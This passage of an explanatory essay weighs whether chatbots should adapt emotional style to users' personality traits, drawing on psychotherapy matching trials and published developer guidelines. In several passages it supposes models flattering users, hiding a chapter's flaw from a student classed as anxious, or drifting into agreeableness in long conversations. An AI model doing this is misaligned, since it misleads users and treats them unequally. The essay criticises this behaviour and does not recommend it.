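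These trials are the best causal evidence that information about how a person is doing can improve the help they get. Therapists used questionnaire results to adjust treatment from one session to the next, and they were free to change anything. None of the trials isolated the effect of changing warmth or directness in the middle of a conversation, or compared feedback with trait-tailoring. Stiles and his co-authors also say that therapists' constant adjusting can hide real differences between treatments.

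### Feeling understood, validated and cared for

Psychologists who study couples and friends have a related idea, perceived partner responsiveness, which Reis (2007) proposed as a central theme for research on relationships. *Lightening the Load* (Visserman et al., 2021) describes its three parts. People feel understood when a partner grasps who they are, including their needs and interests. They feel validated when the partner respects their view of themselves, and cared for when the partner shows warmth and is willing to attend to their needs.

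The person receiving a reply judges whether it is supportive. *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* (2023) describes the usual sequence, in which one person discloses something, the other responds, and the first assesses how far the response conveyed understanding, validation and care. A kind reply can therefore fail if the listener takes it as a brush-off. In the thesis example, a frightened student who is told that one bad evening won't matter may feel misunderstood, even if the reply was meant to be caring.

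Alonso-Ferres, Valor-Segura and Williamson (2025), in *Spanish adaptation of the perceived responsiveness and insensitivity scale*, describe a robust literature in which people who see their partner as more responsive have better relationships. This is again an association, and people in happy relationships may interpret their partner's remarks more generously. Partners have also usually known each other for a long time, so their responsiveness draws on much more than the latest remark.

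It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. Distance alone doesn't seem to break the link between a good working relationship and a good outcome. In a separate analysis of 23 samples, with 1,178 clients who received therapy by internet, email, video or phone, Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of .275, almost the same as for therapy in person. But clients can believe that a human therapist cares what happens to them, even over email.

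Knowing that a program wrote a reply may affect the three parts of perceived responsiveness differently. A model can show understanding by picking up on details, and it can validate someone by taking their account seriously. But people judge care partly by who is responding, so a user who thinks a program cannot care may discount words that would be comforting from a friend. To separate the effect of the words from the effect of the source, an experimenter has to give people identical replies and vary only what they are told about the writer. Comparing human and AI replies without naming their sources measures only the effect of the writing, but a chatbot's users normally know they are talking to a program.

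Feeling heard is also only one of the results that matter. The adolescent with his shoes on the couch probably did not feel validated. A student who talks about their fears with a sympathetic listener until two in the morning may feel well understood but be too tired to defend a thesis at nine.

### Knowing the moment and knowing the person

Critics of the purely responsive view can object that a moment is often hard to interpret without knowing the person. "I'm fine, just tired" means little from someone who says it every evening, but may be alarming from someone who normally writes three cheerful paragraphs. A model needs some idea of how a person usually behaves to notice a change. The definition of perceived responsiveness includes a similar requirement, since understanding someone includes knowing their lasting needs and interests.

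Therapists do adjust to lasting features of their patients. Kramer and Stiles describe a study of two types of therapy in which therapists worked more with the emotions of patients who became over-involved in relationships than with those of patients who kept their distance. In the cognitive-behavioural treatment, therapists also used more cognitive and behavioural techniques with the distant patients. The finding doesn't show whether these adjustments helped the patients.

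Control mastery theory, a school of therapy that Aafjes-van Doorn and colleagues describe, is a stronger example of how the right response in the moment can depend on knowing something lasting about the person. Its therapists write a "plan formulation" for each patient, setting out the patient's goals, the painful events behind their problems, and the harmful beliefs those events left them with. They think patients test these beliefs on the therapist. Someone who believes that their needs drive people away might, for example, cancel a session to see whether the therapist minds. Without the formulation, the therapist could easily miss the test. In single-case studies that Stiles and colleagues cite, when therapists responded in ways that contradicted such a belief, observers rated the patient as more engaged over the next few moments.

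Supporters of responsiveness can accept all of this and still reject trait scores. A plan formulation comes from a person's own history and would make no sense applied to anybody else. Similarly, a chatbot could remember that breathing exercises made this user more anxious in March, or that writing a list calmed them down last time. These memories are about specific events, and the user can correct them if they are wrong. A neuroticism score leaves out those details, so the chatbot has to rely on a general rule about worriers to decide what to advise. Memory also seems to address the earlier complaints about chatbots that forgot their users between sessions better than a personality profile would.

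The PersonaEmp experiments suggested that the wrong memories can be worse than none, and an old memory of the right user might mislead in a similar way. A helper who responds to the moment can also misread it, but the next message may reveal the mistake. Elliott and colleagues advise therapists to treat hesitation or lukewarm agreement as a sign that they have missed the client's meaning, and to correct themselves. A chatbot gets fewer of these signs. It would miss Paula's sigh in a text conversation, and a user who feels misunderstood may close the window without saying so.

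The distinction between memories and traits also blurs as memories accumulate. A model that has talked to somebody for a year can't weigh every old conversation before each reply, so it has to generalise. If it concludes that reassurance usually leaves this user more worried, it has identified a lasting tendency, or a trait in the broad sense. But that conclusion is narrower than a Big Five score and bears directly on whether to reassure the user. It also rests on how this user has responded to reassurance rather than on an assumption that all worriers respond alike. The model can explain the conclusion plainly to the user and ask whether it is right.

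## The case for asking users, and for one steady character

A model that can check its conclusion with the user could also have asked at the start. In the thesis example, it could open by asking whether the student would like a plan or would find it more helpful to talk about the nerves first. The answer would give the model most of the information a neuroticism score was meant to provide, and the student would know why the reply sounded as it did.

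Other critics of hidden inference mainly want the model to stay recognisably the same with everyone. They accept that its tone may change with the occasion, but think its values and honesty shouldn't depend on who it is talking to. A developer could ask users what they prefer and also keep the model's character steady. Psychotherapy researchers have run many studies on giving people what they ask for, while the case for a steady character rests mostly on argument.

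### The benefit of getting what one asked for

Preference accommodation means giving people the help they say they want, in the manner they say they want it. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (2018) pooled 53 studies with more than 16,000 clients. Clients who got what they preferred had better outcomes (d = 0.28), and the odds of dropping out were 1.79 times as high for those who didn't. If 20% of the clients who got their preference dropped out, about 31% of the others would.

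The effect of 0.28 is nearly twice the 0.15 for progress feedback, but the comparison groups were different. The 0.28 compares clients who got their preference with clients who received a treatment or condition they had not preferred. A helper who never asks will still suit some people by luck. If half of users want a plan, half want comfort, and a model gives everybody a plan, asking can help only the half who wanted comfort. If each of them gained 0.28, the average gain would be 0.14. If 80% wanted a plan, it would be about 0.06. Disappointment may also explain part of the effect, since a client who hoped for one therapy and got another may make less effort, whereas users whom a chatbot never asked have had no request turned down.

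The benefit didn't depend on the client's age, gender, ethnicity or education, or on the type of preference. It did vary with the client's diagnosis, the study's design, and when and how researchers measured the outcome, so 0.28 averages rather different results. Choosing a course of therapy is also a bigger decision than choosing the tone of a message.

A user's stated wish is better evidence about which style to use than a trait score. If a user asks for a plan without comforting, the model doesn't need to estimate how prone they are to worry or apply a general rule about people who worry. The user can also draw on memories of being comforted and advised many times before, though those memories may be faulty.

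When users say how they want to be spoken to, they are also giving an instruction. Even if trait scores predicted outcomes as well as stated wishes do, a model that followed the score instead would be overruling an adult's choice. Users can withdraw a wish in a sentence, but they can't easily dispute a score they have never seen. Asking also avoids some of the legal questions about consent to profiling.

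### What people want from a chatbot

In *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, Huang, Xu and Hong (2026) showed 51 people twelve situations based on real stories, including a promotion, a break-up, insomnia and a bereavement. Each came with three replies in random order. One kept to the facts, one added brief sympathy, and one engaged deeply with the person's feelings. The team kept the replies as similar as it could in length and amount of advice, so that participants would choose mainly on emotional style.

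Their choices varied with the situation. Participants more often wanted deep emotion for good news, such as a dream job, and moderate emotion for regret over past mistakes. For a death, they mostly chose deep or moderate emotion, while for a break-up they chose moderate and unemotional responses relatively more often. These contrasts are only suggestive, because no two situations differed significantly after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

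Huang and colleagues say the preferences depend strongly on context, but their test statistic implies that the situation accounted for only about 5% of the variation in choices, after setting aside differences between people. They advise developers to base emotional style on what is happening to the user rather than on who the user is. The only personal characteristic they analyzed was gender, which made no clear difference. They did not measure personality, so the study can't show that traits are irrelevant.

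Participants also said which style they generally favoured before they saw any replies, and rated their satisfaction with each style afterwards.

| Style of reply | Favoured it beforehand | Average satisfaction afterwards | Standard deviation of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emotional | 6 | 4.96 | 2.41 |
| Moderately emotional | 26 | 7.98 | 1.32 |
| Deeply emotional | 19 | 7.96 | 2.18 |

Moderate and deep replies were almost equally popular on average, but participants disagreed much more about the deep ones. A developer who had to choose one style for everyone would sensibly choose the moderate one. Asking users what they prefer would then matter most for those who want much more or much less feeling than that.

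People's answers depend on when they are asked. By the end of a roughly 55-minute session, 23 of the 51 participants had changed their preferred style. The reported counts imply that all six who had wanted unemotional replies gave up that preference after reading some. So rather than asking about style in the abstract, a model may learn more by giving a short reply and then asking whether the user wants something more practical. This also helps people who are too upset to explain what they need, since reacting to an example is easier than describing one.

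### When a wish is a poor guide

People may want a style that doesn't help them. For example, comfort may leave a student happier but no better prepared. Satisfaction ratings can't detect this problem, and Huang and colleagues' participants were judging replies to other people's troubles.

The psychotherapy studies are somewhat reassuring, because clients did better on average when they got what they wanted. But those clients were choosing among treatments and conditions that researchers had thought worth studying, while a chatbot user can ask for anything, including constant agreement. The studies therefore support offering a choice of several reasonable styles more than granting every request.

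A user's request can also outlast the reason for it. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (2026), Illingworth describes telling an AI research tool to fetch only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in the field then began to appear in other forms, and for months the tool left it out. Illingworth noticed only because colleagues kept sending papers that the tool should have found. A forgotten request for bluntness could likewise hurt a user after a bereavement, and the user might conclude that the chatbot had become unkind.

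Part of the answer is to separate requests about manner from requests about content. The model can skip the comforting if the student doesn't want it, and still point out that the sample is small. But if the student wants to hear that the thesis has no weaknesses, complying is flattery in any tone.

When a user's wish seems to work against their own aims, the model can say so and let them decide. OpenAI takes roughly this position in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A chatbot would break that rule if it withheld comfort because it had privately concluded the user needed toughening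 up.

### One character in several tones

Supporters of a steady character want a language model to act much like a good doctor, who speaks differently to a frightened patient and to a colleague but gives both the true diagnosis. One of their reasons is predictability. People learn to interpret an adviser over time, and praise means more from somebody who rarely gives it than from somebody who praises everything. If a model adjusts its warmth to a hidden personality score, a user who reads "this looks solid" can't tell whether the remark reflects the quality of the draft or the model's guess that they are anxious.

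Equal treatment is another reason. Suppose two students submit the same chapter, whose sample is too weak to support its conclusion. The model tells the first student, whom it has classed as anxious, that the chapter is a promising start. It tells the second about the problem with the sample. The first student is spared some distress but loses a chance to fix the problem, and never agreed to that trade-off. Emotional style includes how readily a model challenges people, so adjusting it by trait can easily change what they learn, even if the designers meant to change only the wording.

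Giving every user the same character also makes developers easier to hold to account. The Zurich Model system described earlier can class each of five traits as low, neutral or high, which gives 243 combinations of style rules. To find out how such a system breaks bad news, a tester would have to try many of them. With one character for everyone, a complaint from one user is much better evidence about the replies other users get.

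Giving every user the same character has costs. If that character is too eager to please, every user is affected. A perfectionist may also hear the same words differently from other people, so supporters of tailoring can fairly say that the two students need different wording to reach the same understanding.

A supporter of steady character can accept this, provided that both students come away knowing that the sample is too small and how much that matters. Developers could test for this by asking people with different personalities to list the problems the model had raised, then checking whether the lists agree. But this standard only limits how far a model may adapt. It doesn't determine whether the model should offer the student a plan or comfort at 11 p.m., so a model with a steady character still has to ask, or judge from what the student writes.

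### What developers have published

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. The document generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, partly because training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might learn the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than meeting the person's needs.

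Much of the guidance on feelings concerns the present situation. If a user says their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of help. The document accepts reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection". It also tells Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants.

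The constitution allows Claude's manner to vary a good deal. Companies that build products on Claude can give it a persona, change its default behaviour and stop users from changing it back. Users can make their own adjustments within those limits. Somebody might therefore meet the same model as a terse booking agent on one website and a cheerful tutor on another, without having chosen either.

OpenAI has moved towards letting users decide on style. It published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired most of the detailed style guidance so that style could adapt to what people prefer. The model should still approach questions objectively by default. Users can explicitly ask it to argue from a particular perspective, but it shouldn't do so because it guesses that they would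 like to hear it. Supporters of a steady character draw a similar distinction between tone and substance. *OpenAI Model Spec evolves into comprehensive framework for AI behavior* describes similar earlier guidance, under which users could steer tone implicitly but had to ask explicitly for any change to principles such as truthfulness.

People disagree about where style ends and character begins. The material OpenAI removed included references to kindness and instructions to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz objects that these were never matters of style, and says the revision widened the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. A user should be able to turn warmth off if it is a style. If it is part of the model's character, turning it down should make the model use fewer warm words without making it less concerned for the user.

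The new Spec also covers how a model should use memories of earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, the model should not treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If users ask how the model used their context, it should answer fully and accurately.

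These rules limit trait-tailoring without clearly forbidding it. A model could still guess that someone prefers a gentle tone and act on the guess unless instructed otherwise. Mowshowitz summarizes the guidance as saying that the model should work such information in silently or naturally where it can. A user would then learn about the guess only if they thought to ask. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

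### Settings, and changes that nobody chose

Users do choose some of a chatbot's manner. Çıtak (2025), in *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality*, reports that OpenAI gave ChatGPT separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji in December 2025, each with the options "More", "Less" and "Default". A month earlier it had added preset tones called Professional, Candid and Quirky. A user who picks "Less" warmth has stated a preference and can see it in the menu and change it back. But the same setting applies to a spreadsheet question and a bereavement unless the model uses judgement.

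Other changes come from the developer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* records that in January 2026 the company made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone to context. Users could still select another style, but the manner changed for those who had never chosen one. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records another change on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. Two people with the same question could therefore get different amounts of flattery because of their subscriptions, which is awkward for anyone who values equal treatment. OpenAI did announce the change, so users could find out about it.

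Memory features fall between a user's choice and a model's inference. Illingworth points out that AI tools save things about their users without being asked. A saved note that a user likes short answers may reflect a lasting preference or a remark about one email. The user can correct the note only if they know it exists.

A model's manner can also change when neither the user nor the developer intended it. In *Chameleon LLMs*, Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) measured the apparent personality of several chatbots before and after long conversations with simulated users who had assigned personas. The chatbots' agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness were highly susceptible to the user's influence, while their emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and intellect changed less. The users were simulated and the models are now old, so the shift may differ in size in today's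 chatbots.

If real users have a similar effect, a chatbot with no personality-matching system may still adapt to the personality of whoever is typing. This may not help. A sociable user might get a livelier chatbot when a calmer one would be more useful, and a chatbot that grows more agreeable over a long conversation may become slower to challenge a bad plan. The drift would also be hard to disclose, because a model can report a saved memory or a setting but may have no record of gradually changing its manner over forty messages. A developer who promises a steady character therefore needs to test for it with many kinds of user, at both the start and the end of long conversations.

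## What trials of matching therapy to clients found

Psychotherapy researchers have tested matching on thousands of clients. Some measure each client's characteristics, assign treatments at random, and check whether clients with different characteristics do better with different treatments. Others match half of the clients to a treatment by some rule, give the other half the standard treatment, and compare the two groups. The second method measures what a clinic would gain by adopting the rule, but not which part of the rule produced the gain.

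Nearly all of these trials varied the kind of therapy. Therapies differ in content and length as well as in the therapist's manner, so the results are only indirect evidence about how a chatbot should talk. Research on reactance, the tendency to resist direction or pressure, is the most relevant because it concerns how much the therapist takes charge.

### Project MATCH

In 1989 the US Institute of Medicine urged researchers to study how to match alcohol patients with treatments. The main American funder of alcohol research then paid for Project MATCH, the trial mentioned earlier, which cost $28 million and had more than 1,700 patients. *Is treatment outcome improved if patients match themselves to treatment options?* describes it as a retest of nearly every matching effect reported in earlier trials.

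The researchers' own summary, printed in *Comments on Project MATCH* (1999), gives the design. They recruited 1,726 people in nine US communities. Of these, 952 were outpatients and 774 were "aftercare" patients who had just finished inpatient or intensive day treatment. Each person received one of three individual treatments, chosen at random and spread over 12 weeks:

- Twelve-step facilitation, in 12 sessions, encouraged clients to join Alcoholics Anonymous and work through its programme.
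- Cognitive-behavioural therapy, also in 12 sessions, taught skills for coping with situations that lead to drinking.
- Motivational enhancement therapy, in only four sessions, tried to strengthen the client's own wish to change and deliberately avoided confrontation.

The team ran the trial carefully. Clients attended more than two-thirds of their sessions on average, and over 90% supplied data at each follow-up. Checks on the sessions showed that the three treatments differed as intended. Blood tests and interviews with relatives and friends supported what clients said about their drinking.

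Before the trial, the researchers predicted which clients would do best in which treatment. The summary lists 19 characteristics, and the table below sorts them by how close they are to personality.

| Kind of characteristic | Characteristics tested | Matching effect reported for |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Anger, sociopathy, antisocial personality | Anger |
| Partly personality | Conceptual level (how complexly a person thinks), meaning-seeking, assertion of autonomy, religiosity | None |
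| Drinking history | Severity of alcohol involvement, alcohol dependence, type of alcoholism, past involvement in Alcoholics Anonymous | Alcohol dependence |
| Mental health and functioning | Psychiatric severity, psychiatric diagnosis, cognitive impairment, social functioning | Psychiatric severity |
| Motivation | Readiness for change, confidence in one's ability to change | None that lasted |
| Background | Gender, social support for drinking | Social support for drinking |

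The trials tested none of the Big Five traits by name. They did test anger, which psychologists usually count as part of neuroticism, and sociopathy, which overlaps with low agreeableness and low conscientiousness. But nobody tested whether outgoing or anxious people needed a different treatment.

The first results covered ten of these characteristics and supported a prediction for only one, psychiatric severity. In the sixth month after treatment, outpatients with few or no psychological problems were abstinent on 87% of days if they had received twelve-step treatment, compared with 73% if they had received cognitive-behavioural therapy. By the end of the year the figures were 83% and 80%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Among clients with moderate or severe problems, the three treatments did about equally well. This is an ordinal interaction, like the middle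 row of the invented table on coping scores. A clinic choosing between these two treatments would therefore have reason to offer twelve-step treatment to all its clients rather than sort them by severity.

### The matches that appeared later

Three more effects emerged from the second set of predictions and from a three-year follow-up of the outpatients. *Project MATCH* (Ashton, 1999) reports some results for the opposite kind of client, which show whether the pattern reversed.

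| Characteristic | Clients high on it | Clients low on it | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Better after motivational than cognitive-behavioural therapy | Did least well after motivational therapy | Outpatients, from one to three years |
| Alcohol dependence | Better after twelve-step than cognitive-behavioural therapy | Better after cognitive-behavioural therapy | Aftercare, at one year |
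| Social support for drinking | Better after twelve-step than motivational therapy | Better after motivational therapy | Outpatients, at three years only |

All three look like crossovers. The last was the largest in the trial. Among the half of outpatients whose friends and family most encouraged drinking, those who had received twelve-step treatment were abstinent on 83% of days three years later, compared with 66% for those who had received motivational therapy. Ashton attributes this to Alcoholics Anonymous giving these clients a new social circle that discouraged drinking.

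The 17-point gap overstates what matching would add. A clinic that already gave everyone twelve-step treatment would have had the 83% result without measuring anything. Matching could help it only if it moved the other half of its clients, who had less encouragement to drink, to motivational therapy. Project MATCH researchers later calculated that following all the confirmed matches would produce a fairly modest improvement.

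Chance may also explain some of the matches. By Ashton's count, the three-year follow-up tested 33 predicted matches and found two, those for anger and social support. If every prediction were false and the tests were independent, two or more would still pass a 5% significance threshold about half the time. Ashton still thinks both deserve some trust because the trial had statistical safeguards and both matches make sense. But a dependable effect of personality would probably appear in both outpatients and aftercare patients, and none of the trial's matches did.

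The predictions about sociopathy failed more clearly. Cognitive-behavioural therapy was expected to work especially well for antisocial clients, but they did just as well in the other treatments. Motivational therapy was no better than the others for unmotivated clients, the people it was designed to help.

The anger result is the most relevant to trait-tailoring because anger is a trait and motivational therapy has an unusually gentle manner. But motivational therapy also had different content from cognitive-behavioural therapy and a third as many sessions, so the comparison can't show that the gentleness caused the benefit.

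The trial produced a little evidence about therapists' manner. Ashton reports that motivational therapists did best if they were nurturing and unaggressive, while twelve-step therapists had better results if they were more aggressive and less nurturing. A therapist's personality seemed to suit a method, regardless of the client. The evidence is thin because the trial did not randomly allocate clients to therapists, and a few therapists with unusually poor results may account for much of the pattern.

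The news that nine of the first ten characteristics had failed caused dismay. In *Comments on Project MATCH*, Frederick Glaser compares the trial to the *Titanic* and recalls a message urging people in the field to look for other jobs. He thinks many readers stopped there and missed the later, more positive papers. The researchers' own conclusion was milder. They wrote that assigning clients by these characteristics was not the "compelling requirement" for success that people had supposed, but that the matches were reasonable starting points for planning treatment.

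Glaser also objects that a study of matching is unpersuasive if nobody in it was actually matched. Random assignment partly addresses this, because it put some angry clients in motivational therapy and others in cognitive-behavioural therapy, so researchers can compare them. But it can't show how clients respond when somebody deliberately chooses a treatment for them.

### The British trial

The UKATT Research Team then tested whether the American matches would replicate in Britain. *UK Alcohol Treatment Trial* reported on 742 clients at seven treatment sites. The team gave each client either motivational enhancement therapy or social behaviour and network therapy, a new treatment that helps people build support for changing their drinking. They followed up 93% of clients at three months and 83% at twelve.

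The team tested five hypotheses, most of them drawn from Project MATCH:

- Clients with weak social networks would do better in the network therapy.
- Clients who were not ready to change would do better in motivational therapy.
- Angry clients would do better in motivational therapy.
- The difference between the treatments would depend on the severity of psychiatric problems.
- It would also depend on how dependent the client was on alcohol.

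The researchers confirmed none of their predictions for any outcome at either follow-up. They ran about 130 tests, covering 13 measures of the clients' characteristics and five outcomes at two follow-ups. Six or seven results should have been significant at the 5% level by chance alone, but only two were. Both concerned how much harm clients expected from drinking, and both were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

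The team measured anger with three scores from the questionnaire that Project MATCH had used, covering anger at the time, anger as a lasting trait, and how people express it. None of the three came near a significant interaction with treatment on any outcome. If gentle therapy suits angry people, this trial should have had a fair chance of detecting it.

The British trial did not repeat the American one exactly, however. Only motivational therapy was used in both, so the British team couldn't retest the matches that compared twelve-step with cognitive-behavioural therapy, and it made no prediction about their direction. In the American trial, the effect of social support appeared only after three years, while the British follow-up ended after one. The network therapy contained many cognitive-behavioural elements, which makes the anger comparison closer than it might seem, but the two British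 treatments may have differed less in manner than the American pair did.

The team concluded that matching of this kind was unlikely to improve alcohol treatment much. It limited that conclusion to systematic matching, in which a clinic assesses clients beforehand and assigns them by rule, and said the trial had no bearing on the skill of adjusting treatment to an individual as it proceeds. The result is therefore compatible with the case for responsiveness. It is harder to reconcile with the case for trait-tailoring, because a system that scores a user's personality and looks up a style is also following a rule.

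### Directive therapists and reactant clients

The best evidence for matching concerns how much a therapist directs the client. *Resistance/Reactance Level* (Beutler, Harwood and colleagues, 2011) defines directiveness as how far the therapist sets the pace and direction of therapy and controls what happens. This differs from directness, because a therapist can speak bluntly and still leave the decision to the client, or steer the client firmly in a soothing tone. In the thesis example, "pick four slides, practise one sentence for each and stop at midnight" is directive, while "what would help most in the next hour?" is not.

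Beutler and colleagues reason that instructions limit a person's freedom, and that some people are especially sensitive to such limits. One of their examples is Ray, a 34-year-old cocaine user whose lawyer had sent him to therapy. Ray sat in sullen silence for two sessions and did his homework in obviously wrong ways. For such clients, they recommend that therapists listen more, give fewer instructions, use self-directed tasks and present any homework as an experiment. They expect cooperative clients to do better with a therapist who takes the lead.

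One review pooled 12 comparisons covering about 1,100 patients and found that well-matched patients did better than poorly matched ones by 0.82 standard deviations. A later review, *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, covered 13 studies with 1,208 patients and found almost the same difference, 0.79. If scores follow a bell curve, the average well-matched patient did better than about 79% of the poorly matched ones. Highly reactant patients did better with a reflective, nondirective therapist, while the others did better with a directive one, though "to a lesser degree".

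This is the nearest precedent for trait-tailored style. It concerns a lasting trait and an aspect of manner that a chatbot could change with one sentence of instructions. Different styles also worked better for different clients, as they must for matching to help. Similarly, Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Alcohol Treatment Matrix cell A4*, a guide to research on alcohol treatment, cites a 2006 review that attributed differences in which clients suit which therapies more to interpersonal style, such as whether the therapist or the client leads, than to specific techniques.

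Even at face value, though, the effect of 0.79 is larger than the gain from matching. As with client preferences, a therapist who used one style for everybody would suit some patients anyway. Suppose that half of patients are highly reactant. The other half benefit from directive therapy, but by less than the highly reactant half benefit from nondirective therapy, so a therapist who was nondirective with everyone would lose less than 0.4 standard deviations on average by not matching. That would still be worthwhile, at more than twice the effect of giving therapists progress feedback.

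### Doubts about the reactance figures

The figures may be too high. Taken literally, the reactance result implies that matching one aspect of a therapist's manner to the client matters at least as much as having therapy at all. A review of 115 trials of therapy for depression found an average benefit of 0.68 over comparison groups, which fell to 0.22 when the reviewers kept only the high-quality trials.

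Beutler and colleagues started from nearly 30 studies they had discussed in an earlier review, searched for more, and kept a "carefully selected" set with fairly uniform methods. Beutler was an author of five of the 12 comparisons. People who already know the results can unintentionally select studies that favour the hypothesis, although the criteria may have been sensible and researchers often know their own field's studies best.

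More than half of the evidence also comes from one trial, Project MATCH. Four of the 12 comparisons, with 586 of the 1,102 patients, are reanalyses of its data by Karno and Longabaugh. Beutler and colleagues counted them separately because the measures and samples differed, but some people may appear more than once. Without those four, the average weighted by sample size falls from 0.82 to about 0.64. The remaining studies have 516 patients in total, fewer than the British alcohol trial, which isn't in the analysis and found no sign that angry clients needed motivational therapy.

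Karno and Longabaugh (2004) measured directiveness in two ways. When they classed it by treatment, with motivational therapy as the less directive option, the effect of matching it to clients' anger was 0.43. When observers rated how directive the therapists were, the effect was 1.16. The ratings may be a better measure, since therapists using the same manual can behave very differently. But researchers had randomly assigned only the treatments, not the therapists' behaviour, which may have depended on how clients were doing. A client who has started drinking again may argue more, for example, and the therapist may respond by giving more instructions. Directiveness would then be associated with bad outcomes in angry clients even if it did them no harm.

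Seven of the 12 comparisons used only the type of therapy to measure directiveness, and their weighted average is about 0.54. Two of those seven used a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder as a sign of high resistance. Every patient in those two had the diagnosis, so they could show which treatment suited resistant patients but not whether other patients needed something different. They supply two of the four results that Smith and Sechrest require to show an interaction.

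The reported precision is hard to believe as well. For a study of 108 patients, the analysis gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.61. An ordinary comparison of 108 people in two groups would have an interval about four times as wide. The effects in individual comparisons ranged from 0.14 to 1.40, which Beutler and colleagues take as a sign that other, unmeasured factors also influenced the results.

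Developers would also have to contend with researchers' disagreement about how to measure reactance. The studies used anger scales, general personality inventories and observers' ratings, and Beutler and colleagues acknowledge that the available measures correlate weakly or inconsistently with one another. A chatbot that inferred "reactance" from a user's messages might be estimating something different from what the trials measured.

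The effect may still be real, since the comparisons mostly favour matching and it is plausible that stubborn people resist orders. But the simplest way to apply it may not require a personality estimate. Drug and Alcohol Findings describes a 1993 experiment in which heavy drinkers resisted less and drank less after a non-confrontational interview than after an openly challenging one. If most people respond badly to pressure, a model could avoid it with everyone and become more directive with users who ask for that. The same guide reports that motivational interviewing is not always better than more directive approaches, so a gentle default would probably fail to help some people too.

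### Coping style

Reactance is one of several client characteristics that American psychologists now recommend considering. *A new therapy for each patient* (2018) introduces the work of an American Psychological Association task force that commissioned meta-analyses of adapting therapy to clients. The task force's list also includes attachment style, coping style, culture, religion, stage of change and the client's preferences.

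Coping style is the other item close to personality. Some people tend to turn distress inward, through worry and self-blame, while others turn it outward, through impulsive or aggressive behaviour. The usual hypothesis is that people who turn distress inward gain more from therapy that explores feelings and builds insight, and those who turn it outward gain more from practical work on symptoms and skills.

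In the thesis example, this hypothesis would favour talking to a self-critical student about the fear and giving an impulsive student a plan. But it compares whole courses of therapy that aim at different kinds of change. Insight gained over several months differs from a few sympathetic sentences at 11 p.m., so evidence for matching therapy to coping style would be only weak evidence for matching reassurance to it.

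### Personalised treatment against standard treatment

Research on personalisation has widened since the alcohol trials. *Efficacy of personalized psychological interventions* (Nye, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2023) reviewed 17 randomised trials with 7,617 participants. The researchers in each trial planned from the start to personalise treatment, so these trials measure more directly what a clinic could gain.

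Nine trials, with 5,134 participants, provided enough data for a comparison with standard treatment. Personalised treatment did better by 0.22 standard deviations. The average fell to 0.14 when the reviewers removed two trials with a high risk of bias, whose own average was 0.57. An effect of 0.14 is about the same as the benefit of progress feedback. Nye and colleagues calculate that one extra patient would do well for roughly every 13 treated, which is about 79 in every 1,000. (The paper gives 127 per 1,000, which appears to be a slip.)

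The results varied with what the researchers personalised.

| What they personalised | Trials | Participants | Advantage over standard treatment (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, such as modules or techniques | 4 | 1,100 | 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.74 |
| Intensity, such as brief help or full therapy | 3 | 3,359 | 0.14 | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| The whole type of therapy | 2 | 675 | 0.06 | -0.10 to 0.21 |

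Choosing a type of therapy for each client, which was the aim of Project MATCH, had the smallest estimated benefit, and the true benefit could easily be zero. Choosing components of therapy had a larger estimated benefit, but the range of plausible values is very wide and the trials' results differed considerably. Both trials in the bottom row matched clients by informal judgement, so a more systematic rule might do better.

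Most of the trials tailored therapy to things a clinician would ask about at a first appointment, such as symptoms, additional disorders, goals or an individual account of the person's problems. The trial that came closest to testing a personality trait, by Kadden and colleagues in 2001, matched patients in alcohol treatment by their levels of sociopathy and other psychological problems. Matched patients suffered fewer harmful consequences from drinking but did no better on the measures of abstinence and heavy drinking.

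None of the 17 trials personalised the therapist's style of interaction, such as how directive to be. Nye and colleagues list this as a gap for future research. The average of 0.22 therefore isn't evidence that matching a chatbot's warmth to a user's personality would help.

The individual results of the 14 trials that compared personalised with standard treatment are less encouraging than the average. Personalised treatment did better in eight trials, but in three of them only for some patients, and in a fourth (Kadden's) on only one of three main outcomes. Five trials found no significant difference, and in one the standard treatment did better. Many participants also knew that their treatment had been personalised, which may have raised their hopes and their ratings. A chatbot that told users it had adapted to their personality could have the same effect even if the adaptation itself didn't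 help.

*The efficacy of personalized psychological interventions in adolescents* (Li, Gleeson and colleagues, 2024) combined seven studies of teenagers, with 1,347 participants in total, and found an advantage of 0.21 for personalised treatment. This does not independently support the similar adult result of 0.22, because the team's statistical method updates a starting expectation with the data, and the team based that expectation on the adult figure. With more neutral starting expectations, the estimate changed little, but the range of plausible values included zero.

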